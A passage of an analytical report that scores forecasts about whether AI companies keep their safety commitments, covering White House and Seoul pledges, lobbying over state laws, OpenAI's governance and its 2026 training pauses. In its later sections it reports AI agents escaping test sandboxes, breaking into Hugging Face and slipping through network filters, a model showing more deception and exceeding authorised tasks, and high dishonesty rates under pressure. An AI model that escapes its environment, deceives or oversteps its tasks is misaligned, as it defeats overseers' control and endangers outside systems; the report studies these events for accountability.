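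In 2023, Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had argued the opposite, that safety frameworks would make a real pause more likely. They reasoned that a company would refuse to stop work now but might agree to name conditions for stopping later. If those conditions arrived, staff, the public and governments could hold the company to its word. Lawmakers could also copy the conditions into law. Christiano said that voluntary frameworks were no substitute for regulation.

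### The White House commitments

The first big set of promises came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were less precise than a framework. They included searching models for dangerous flaws before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

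Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average for securing model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

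| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks the commitments list | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

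The pattern looks like what a forecaster who considered only commercial incentives would expect. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises them, but few documented the promises that don't attract customers.

But the scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could guard its model weights well and say nothing, since describing its security could help attackers. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies could also earn points without doing anything. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

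The promises were worded vaguely enough that two people scoring the same evidence initially agreed on only 76 percent of the scores. Nobody scored the companies before they made the promises, so there is also no baseline. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. The study therefore can't show that the promises changed the companies' conduct. The car makers' promise about automatic brakes was much easier to check because it had measurable targets.

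### The Seoul commitments and the pledges to pause

Companies made a firmer promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that level.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine leading companies, seven of which had signed. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks by June 2026. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai had not, more than a year after the deadline.

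The index's seven outside reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do, and OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards. The reviewers worried that such clauses would encourage a race to the bottom. If every company has such a clause, one company that relaxes its rules can allow all the others to relax theirs.

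The Institute is a campaigning body, so readers should discount its grades somewhat. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Several members of the panel are prominent critics of the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models. A panel with other views might have given Anthropic, which came first, a higher grade than C+. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

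This evidence supports Hermle and Leicht only in part. The four companies weakened the clause that would have burdened them most, but none of the companies discarded its framework, and most made theirs longer. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index partly because its new framework is more detailed. Google DeepMind's safety team writes in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that it "substantially strengthened" its framework and was the first to add a section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

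Hermle and Leicht also noted in 2024 that Meta had not published a framework and seemed to face no consequences. Meta has since published one, so some pressure evidently worked. They would probably reply that even a company interested only in profit has a reason to publish a framework, because doing so makes regulation look less urgent.

### xAI's honesty threshold

Few safety frameworks contain a numerical threshold that an outsider can check. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published one with such a threshold and within a week released a model that didn't meet it.

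xAI had signed the Seoul commitments. In the draft framework it published in February 2025, xAI (2025) left thresholds blank, writing "X%" where a figure should go, and said it would choose them later. That July it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported. The finished framework is dated 20 August. In it, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model's dishonesty rate stay below one in two on a test called MASK.

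In the test, a model is asked a question neutrally, to find out what it believes, and is then pressured to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it. xAI's limit was lenient, since a model that lied on 49 of 100 questions would pass.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives that model's dishonesty rate as 71.9 percent. xAI released it anyway and gave reasons. The model was for writing code, and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It was also less capable than Grok 4 of helping someone build a weapon. xAI suggested that its own safety training might have raised the rate, by teaching the model to answer every question that did not show clear criminal intent.

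These reasons might justify an exception, but the framework did not provide for one. According to the model card itself, people can use the model for general chat. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a campaigning group that tracks AI companies' promises, says that dishonesty may matter more in a model that carries out tasks by itself than in one that only talks (Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

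Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, drew attention to the breach in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) and said that xAI had not directly acknowledged it. The Information then reported the story. Stein-Perlman also thinks that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If he is right, the release may have added very little danger, but it is still good evidence of how xAI treats its promises.

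xAI later got under its limit, though barely. Gallagher gives a figure of 49 percent for Grok 4.1 Thinking (she calls it an honesty rate, but it is almost certainly the dishonesty rate). In the next version of the framework, from December 2025, xAI (2025) kept the one-in-two limit. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 has no numerical limit on dishonesty. In it, xAI (2026) says that it uses "a set of benchmarks" and releases a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. An outsider can no longer catch xAI breaking the honesty rule, because there is no figure to compare a model with.

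### Google's late safety reports

Google's lapses were less clear-cut. In the spring of 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had been promising a report for a week without publishing one. In August a group of British lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They also complained that the card Google eventually published had little information about outside testing, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, and that Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the model.

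A similar dispute followed on 12 February 2026, when Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, called it "a major upgrade". The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's framework requires new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", but Google published none with the release.

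When the Midas Project asked why, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it turned out that Deep Think had already been running on it. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that Google corrected its first statement but maintained that its framework had not required new tests. He welcomed the testing but called the delay in sharing it unacceptable.

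Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) later reported reassuring results from a full evaluation that concentrated on Deep Think. The model did not reach any of the critical levels at which Google considers a capability a severe risk. In cyberattack tests, it did worse with Deep Think than without it, once Google allowed for the extra computing Deep Think used. The card doesn't include the test dates, so readers can't tell from it whether Google ran the tests before the upgrade.

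Google had handled the previous version more carefully. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* says that safety testers would get the original Gemini 3 Deep Think before subscribers did. So the record shows Google releasing models before publishing the evidence, not skipping tests to save time. Publishing late is a smaller fault than skipping tests, but it meant outsiders couldn't check Google's assurances during the week when they most needed to.

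### Lobbying over safety laws

Within weeks, a California bill tested Hermle and Leicht's claim about outside constraints. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and accept liability for some catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic objected to the first version, helped change it, and then said the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

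California passed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later. It requires large frontier companies to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The Illinois legislature passed another safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The table summarises the positions that the Future of Life Institute collected.

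| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | Endorsed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Trade group opposed | Declined |
| xAI | Musk supported | No public stance | No public stance | Signed the safety chapter only |

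The companies opposed the demanding bill more than the lighter ones, so the evidence for Hermle and Leicht's view is less clear than if every company had fought every rule. Supporting SB 53 committed a company to little new if it had already promised in Seoul to publish a framework. OpenAI, Google and Meta also asked Congress in 2025 to override state AI laws with a single national standard. There are respectable reasons to prefer one standard to fifty, but the White House's March 2026 recommendations proposed overriding the state laws without any federal requirement for safety frameworks, according to Gallagher. A company that supports only federal rules may therefore be supporting no rules in practice.

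Political spending follows the same pattern. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start Leading the Future, a group that opposes mandatory safety testing before release and has raised more than $125 million. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side.

The laws have also given companies a reason to avoid precise promises. Before SB 53, breaking a safety framework in California led at worst to bad publicity. Now it can lead to a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small amount for a large AI company. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Still, a company can avoid the risk of a fine by writing a framework too vague to violate. This may be why xAI removed its honesty threshold, though it also rewrote the document around the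 terms of the EU code, so the change could have had other causes. Gallagher accuses Anthropic of something similar for writing a separate, thinner framework to satisfy the California law.

Christiano correctly predicted that lawmakers would build on the companies' frameworks. Hermle and Leicht expected the resulting laws to be weaker than ones legislators wrote from scratch, and their concern was justified. Legislators who want firm commitments have to specify the minimum content, or the law will reward the companies that promise least.

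### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in July that these statements were conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time and under terms that each could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

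Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown again in September and gave more details in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies and the government to have the power to block dangerous training. A company that builds a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He does not want a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed the September call, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture".

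Sacks thinks the leading companies want rules that hold back their competitors. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has made the same accusation, though Mistral competes with the leaders and has its own interest in light regulation. The leading companies may instead be sincerely worried. A company with either motive would ask for rules that bind everyone, so the calls for rules are little evidence of motive. The conditions attached to those calls are little evidence either. In a race model, a frightened company that stops alone loses its place and removes only part of the danger, so it too would insist that its rivals stop.

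The founders' early statements are better evidence for deciding between the two readings. Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014. Neither had a lead to protect at the time, which suggests that the worry was real. But xAI, which Musk founded, received a failing grade in the Institute's index, so a founder's sincere worry does not reliably predict how the company will behave.

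A waiting period falls on whichever company has just built the strongest model, which could easily be Anthropic, so a company that only wanted to hamper others would be unlikely to propose one. Outside testing and risk assessments, however, cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic's support for that law is difficult to explain as an attack on start-ups, though it could still have been a way to bind OpenAI and Google.

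Lobbying is the evidence least consistent with sincere concern about safety. Google's trade group opposed the Illinois bill the same year Hassabis spoke in favour of a pause. But trade groups represent many companies, and Hassabis does not run Google's lobbying, so this may be another case where it is misleading to treat a company as a single decision-maker. OpenAI has moved towards supporting regulation, opposing SB 1047 in 2024 but endorsing the Illinois bill in 2026. Anthropic's record is the most consistent with its public warnings, although it negotiated changes to SB 1047 before supporting it.

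The companies most plausibly have both motives, in proportions that differ between them. A company that has to restrain itself, for whatever reason, wants its rivals to do the same, as Meta did when it urged TikTok and YouTube to accept limits on teenagers' use. These companies are therefore more likely to cooperate with a binding rule than to slow down alone. The calls have not yet produced such a rule, and Gan's forecast that September's White House accord will not slow the companies down has not yet been resolved.

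### Verdicts

| Conduct | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the White House commitments, 2023 to 2024 | Unscorable | Unscorable |
| Publishing frameworks after Seoul, 2024 to 2026 | Partly right | Partly right |
| Keeping pledges to pause, to mid-2026 | Hit | Hit |
| xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Hit | Hit |
| Google's Deep Think upgrade, February 2026 | Partly right | Unscorable |
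| Positions on state safety laws, 2024 to 2026 | Partly right | Unscorable |
| Calls for a coordinated slowdown, 2026 | Unscorable | Unscorable |

The verdicts on pause pledges and state laws are based on Hermle and Leicht's forecasts, and the others are based on reconstructed ones. Hermle and Leicht get credit for a broad forecast on the pledges because they considered public pressure and correctly judged that it would be too weak. The broad verdict on xAI is a hit because xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report a month earlier and faced criticism but no known penalty, so an outsider could have guessed that breaking the honesty rule would do the company little harm.

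The forecast that companies will either resist constraints or shape them is too broad to test on state laws, because it covers nearly everything a company might do. A stricter version, that companies will oppose any law that would cost them money, can be tested. It was right about OpenAI, Google and Meta, which opposed SB 1047, but wrong about Anthropic.

Christiano and Hubinger's forecast is harder to judge because it concerned the chance of a pause rather than whether one would happen. No frontier company is publicly known to have stopped work because a model crossed a threshold in the company's framework. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, but it did so after security incidents. Companies also weakened the pledges, which is evidence against the idea that they would feel bound by conditions they set themselves, at least while their rivals had not accepted the same conditions.

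## OpenAI from its 2018 charter to the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's founders tried to limit commercial pressure through the organisation's legal structure as well as through promises. Its history is therefore the best test of Hermle and Leicht's claim that such structures will not withstand that pressure. They published the claim in July 2024, so what it would have predicted about earlier events has to be reconstructed.

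### The original limits on profit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders, and its board's duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit everyone.

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter promising that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that don't mind who wins have no reason to cut safety, and a promise to help a rival is an attempt to create that indifference.

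OpenAI also needed money for computing, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investment. The nonprofit controlled this company, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. A cap that high would matter only if AGI made OpenAI extraordinarily rich, so it did little to restrain the ordinary pursuit of profit.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise to help a rival. It decides for itself whether another company shares its values and how close that company is to AGI. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. An outsider who believed this forecast could argue that the condition for helping had been met, but OpenAI kept competing.

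### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

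The board had the legal power to refuse, but it would then have controlled a company with almost no employees, whose main supplier was helping the staff start again elsewhere. A broad forecaster usually counts the need to keep staff as a reason for a company to be careful. Here, staff pressure defeated the board, which was supposed to put the mission first. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, though they also had reason to be angry that the board had barely explained its decision.

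The crisis is better evidence about who held power at OpenAI than about how the company treated safety. WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired to review Altman's dismissal, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If she is right, safety was part of the reason trust broke down.

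### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The promise was less generous than it sounded because OpenAI fixed the amount in 2023. If the company had 100 units of computing power that July and doubled its supply every year, the promised 20 units would be only 1.25 percent of the 1,600 units it had four years later.

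OpenAI apparently did not deliver even that. Fortune reported, citing about six people, that the team never received its 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

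Research on problems that may arise years later is easy to postpone when a product team needs the same processors now. A narrow forecaster would therefore have predicted that OpenAI would break its promise. A broad forecaster would have found this harder to predict, because breaking the promise lost OpenAI two of its best-known researchers, and nobody could say beforehand how much the company valued them.

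### The silenced former staff

That same week, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares had made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. The agreement also forbade people to mention its existence, which is probably why it had stayed secret.

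Altman said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within a week of the article, OpenAI was releasing former employees from the terms. Once public, the terms could only hurt recruitment, and dropping them cost little money. The quick change therefore shows that OpenAI cared about its reputation with staff, but not that it would sacrifice much to protect it.

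Dropping the terms may have hurt OpenAI more later than it did at the time. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and 11 other former employees filed a court brief against OpenAI's plan to change its structure. As at Meta, former staff could still influence the company through courts and regulators.

### The clause about rivals

The safety rules that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, its *Preparedness Framework*, define two main levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk from a "High" capability before it releases the model. A "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

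This version introduced the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival's risky release. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

These conditions make the clause better than a blanket exemption, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of them. The clause also helps OpenAI keep competing when a rival is careless, whereas the 2018 charter committed it to stop competing if a careful rival was ahead.

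### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, five months after Hermle and Leicht published their forecast, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the company. Investors had pressed for a more conventional structure, and a funding round led by SoftBank would have shrunk from $40 billion to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Hermle and Leicht had described almost exactly this pressure from funders.

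But OpenAI also needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both oversee charities, and neither had a stake in OpenAI's profits. A coalition of charities and community groups urged California to protect nonprofit assets that the coalition valued at more than $300 billion, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

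The two officials continued to press OpenAI while they reviewed the new plan. That September they met the company's lawyers and wrote to it about reports of harm to children who used its products (The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*).

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and kept the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent. The cap on returns disappeared. In exchange for not opposing the plan, the attorneys general set conditions, including these:

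- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

Hermle and Leicht were right about the cap and investor pressure but wrong, or at least premature, about control, which survived because charity law gave officials the power to demand it. But that control has yet to face a serious test. Almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the change, so to use it they would mostly have to overrule decisions they had made as company directors.

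Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury decided that he had sued too late, which made it easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the public, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned the mission.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing code and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered the safeguards against misalignment in the company's framework. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

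OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz read the framework and concluded that the wording was clear.

OpenAI may sincerely have intended the narrower rule. But it discovered the ambiguity when the broader rule would have hindered a release, and nobody outside the company could settle which rule applied before the model went on sale. California's maximum fine of $1 million was trivial for a company that investors valued at $730 billion. Both a narrow and a broad forecaster would have expected the release.

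In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with California and EU law. OpenAI (2026) says its original framework includes practices that go beyond what the law currently requires. If the courts treat only the new document as binding, the state will have little power over those extra practices. Gallagher had criticised Anthropic for a similar arrangement.

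### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then restricted its research and, over the next two months, slowed or stopped work several times.

On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyberattack ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI said Astra had not taken part in the break-in. This is the clearest known case of a frontier company slowing work because a model might have crossed a threshold in its framework. It partly supports Christiano and Hubinger's prediction that such thresholds would make a pause more likely, although the recent break-in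 may have made OpenAI stricter.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. The expanded monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the runs it monitored.

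The slowdown hardly delayed Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and described stronger safeguards for release. By 11 September, customers were using the model so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

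This incident was less serious than the earlier ones, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The newspaper also reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services kept running, so the company lost no sales directly. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it now trains its strongest models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

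During the second pause, OpenAI put off another release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

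### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who had approved the restructuring a year earlier, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, misled the public about its safeguards and refused to give investigators details. He also says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

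These are allegations, and OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). But OpenAI's admission about gaps in its monitoring supports part of the complaint. The restructuring agreement had also required a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That committee did not prevent the break-in, and a power to halt releases offers little protection against an accident during internal testing.

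### Why OpenAI held back

A narrow forecaster would have expected OpenAI to keep training. Like Uber before the Tempe crash, it was behind its main rival and losing money. Its revenue rose to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, while Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI paused anyway, which could reflect its leaders' values, their fear of liability or their reaction to the accident.

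The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that values, and not just incentives, influenced OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI acted on results from its own tests, before the model had harmed any customer. The news first came from the Wall Street Journal rather than OpenAI, so publicity was probably not the main purpose. However, businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so withholding the model may just have been good product management. The delay was also short, which weakens the evidence.

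Fear of liability was also a reasonable motive. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman personally, weeks before the company expected to file to go public (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*). After the break-in, a coalition of states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Bonta says his office was involved from the start. A company that changes nothing after such a warning looks reckless in court, and new investors dislike open-ended legal risks.

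Nobody can say how large that risk was. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $25 billion if it counted one violation for each of 10 million misled customers. An order restricting how OpenAI trains its models could matter more than either penalty.

OpenAI's disclosures fit a mixture of motives. A company concerned only with liability would be unlikely to volunteer that its monitoring had gaps and that its safety case had rested on a false assumption. Yet California says OpenAI responded to subpoenas mostly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. Companies expecting a lawsuit normally do this, and a company sincerely worried about safety might do the same on its lawyers' advice.

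The timing suggests that OpenAI was reacting to the break-in. Its framework had existed in some form since 2023, but the company is not known to have paused training under it before the break-in. Many of its later changes also concerned the failure that had embarrassed it, agents getting out onto the internet. Uber likewise corrected the specific faults behind the Tempe crash. But the break-in also gave OpenAI better information about the danger, and a company with good values would change its behaviour in response to such information.

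Staff pressure probably contributed. According to Siddiqui, employees had resigned and former researchers had issued warnings before Altman raised the idea of a joint pause at a company meeting. The staff had used their power in 2023 to bring back a popular chief executive, but by 2026 some were pushing for caution.

The pause also has less flattering explanations. Liu reports that some people online suspected it was marketing, or a way to excuse a disappointing training run. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, and the pause might have freed training processors to serve paying customers, although there is no evidence that OpenAI paused for that reason. Anthropic had also frozen some of its training after similar incidents, according to Beijing Business Today, so stopping would put OpenAI at less of a competitive disadvantage.

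OpenAI's later conduct could help distinguish between the main explanations. If it cares about safety for its own sake, it should sometimes pause work over a danger that no outsider knows about, and keep paying for extra monitoring after the lawsuits end. Caution driven by liability should weaken if courts dismiss the claims or Congress overrides state law, and should be weakest in areas where plaintiffs can't sue. A reaction to the accident should fade as months pass without another one, whatever the courts do, and should extend less to unrelated dangers, such as help with biological weapons. These tests aren't possible yet, because the lawsuit is new and the break-in is less than six months old.

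OpenAI itself doubts that restraint by individual companies is enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for "government interventions that shift incentives" as well as collective action by the companies. But President Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), so for now most of the legal pressure comes from the states.

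### Verdicts

| Conduct | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The charter's promise to help a safer rival, 2018 to 2026 | Unscorable | Unscorable |
| Altman's reinstatement, November 2023 | Hit | Hit |
| The promise of computing power, 2023 to 2024 | Hit | Unscorable |
| The use and withdrawal of non-disparagement terms, to May 2024 | Partly right | Hit |
| The restructuring, 2024 to 2025 | Partly right | Hit |
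| The release of GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Hit | Hit |
| Monitoring of models in testing, before July 2026 | Hit | Unscorable |
| The training pauses, August to October 2026 | Miss | Hit |
| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Miss | Unscorable |

The narrow verdict on the restructuring is based on Hermle and Leicht's forecast, and the other verdicts are based on reconstructed forecasts. The clause about rivals has no row of its own because the verdict on companies' pledges to pause already covers it. The verdict on the promise of computing power assumes that Leike and Fortune's sources are right.

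The training pauses count in favor of the broad forecast. Uber and Cruise had both taken their self-driving cars off the road after serious accidents, so an outsider in July 2026 could have expected OpenAI to pause too. The forecast can't be scored on GPT-6.1 Astra because outsiders knew neither the test results nor how damaging a bad release would be.

The two simple rules had mixed success. The assumption that OpenAI would keep its promises was wrong about the computing power and probably about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it correctly predicted that OpenAI would slow work on Astra. Assuming that the company would act as it had the year before failed to predict the pauses.

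## Anthropic's scaling policy and its refusal of Pentagon terms

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as the more careful company. In the last week of February 2026, it dropped its most demanding safety promise, then refused to let the US military use its models without limits, despite government threats to punish it. A forecaster who considered only near-term revenue would have predicted the first decision but not the second. The same leaders made both decisions within days, so general claims about the company's character or competitors cannot explain the difference.

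### The promise to pause

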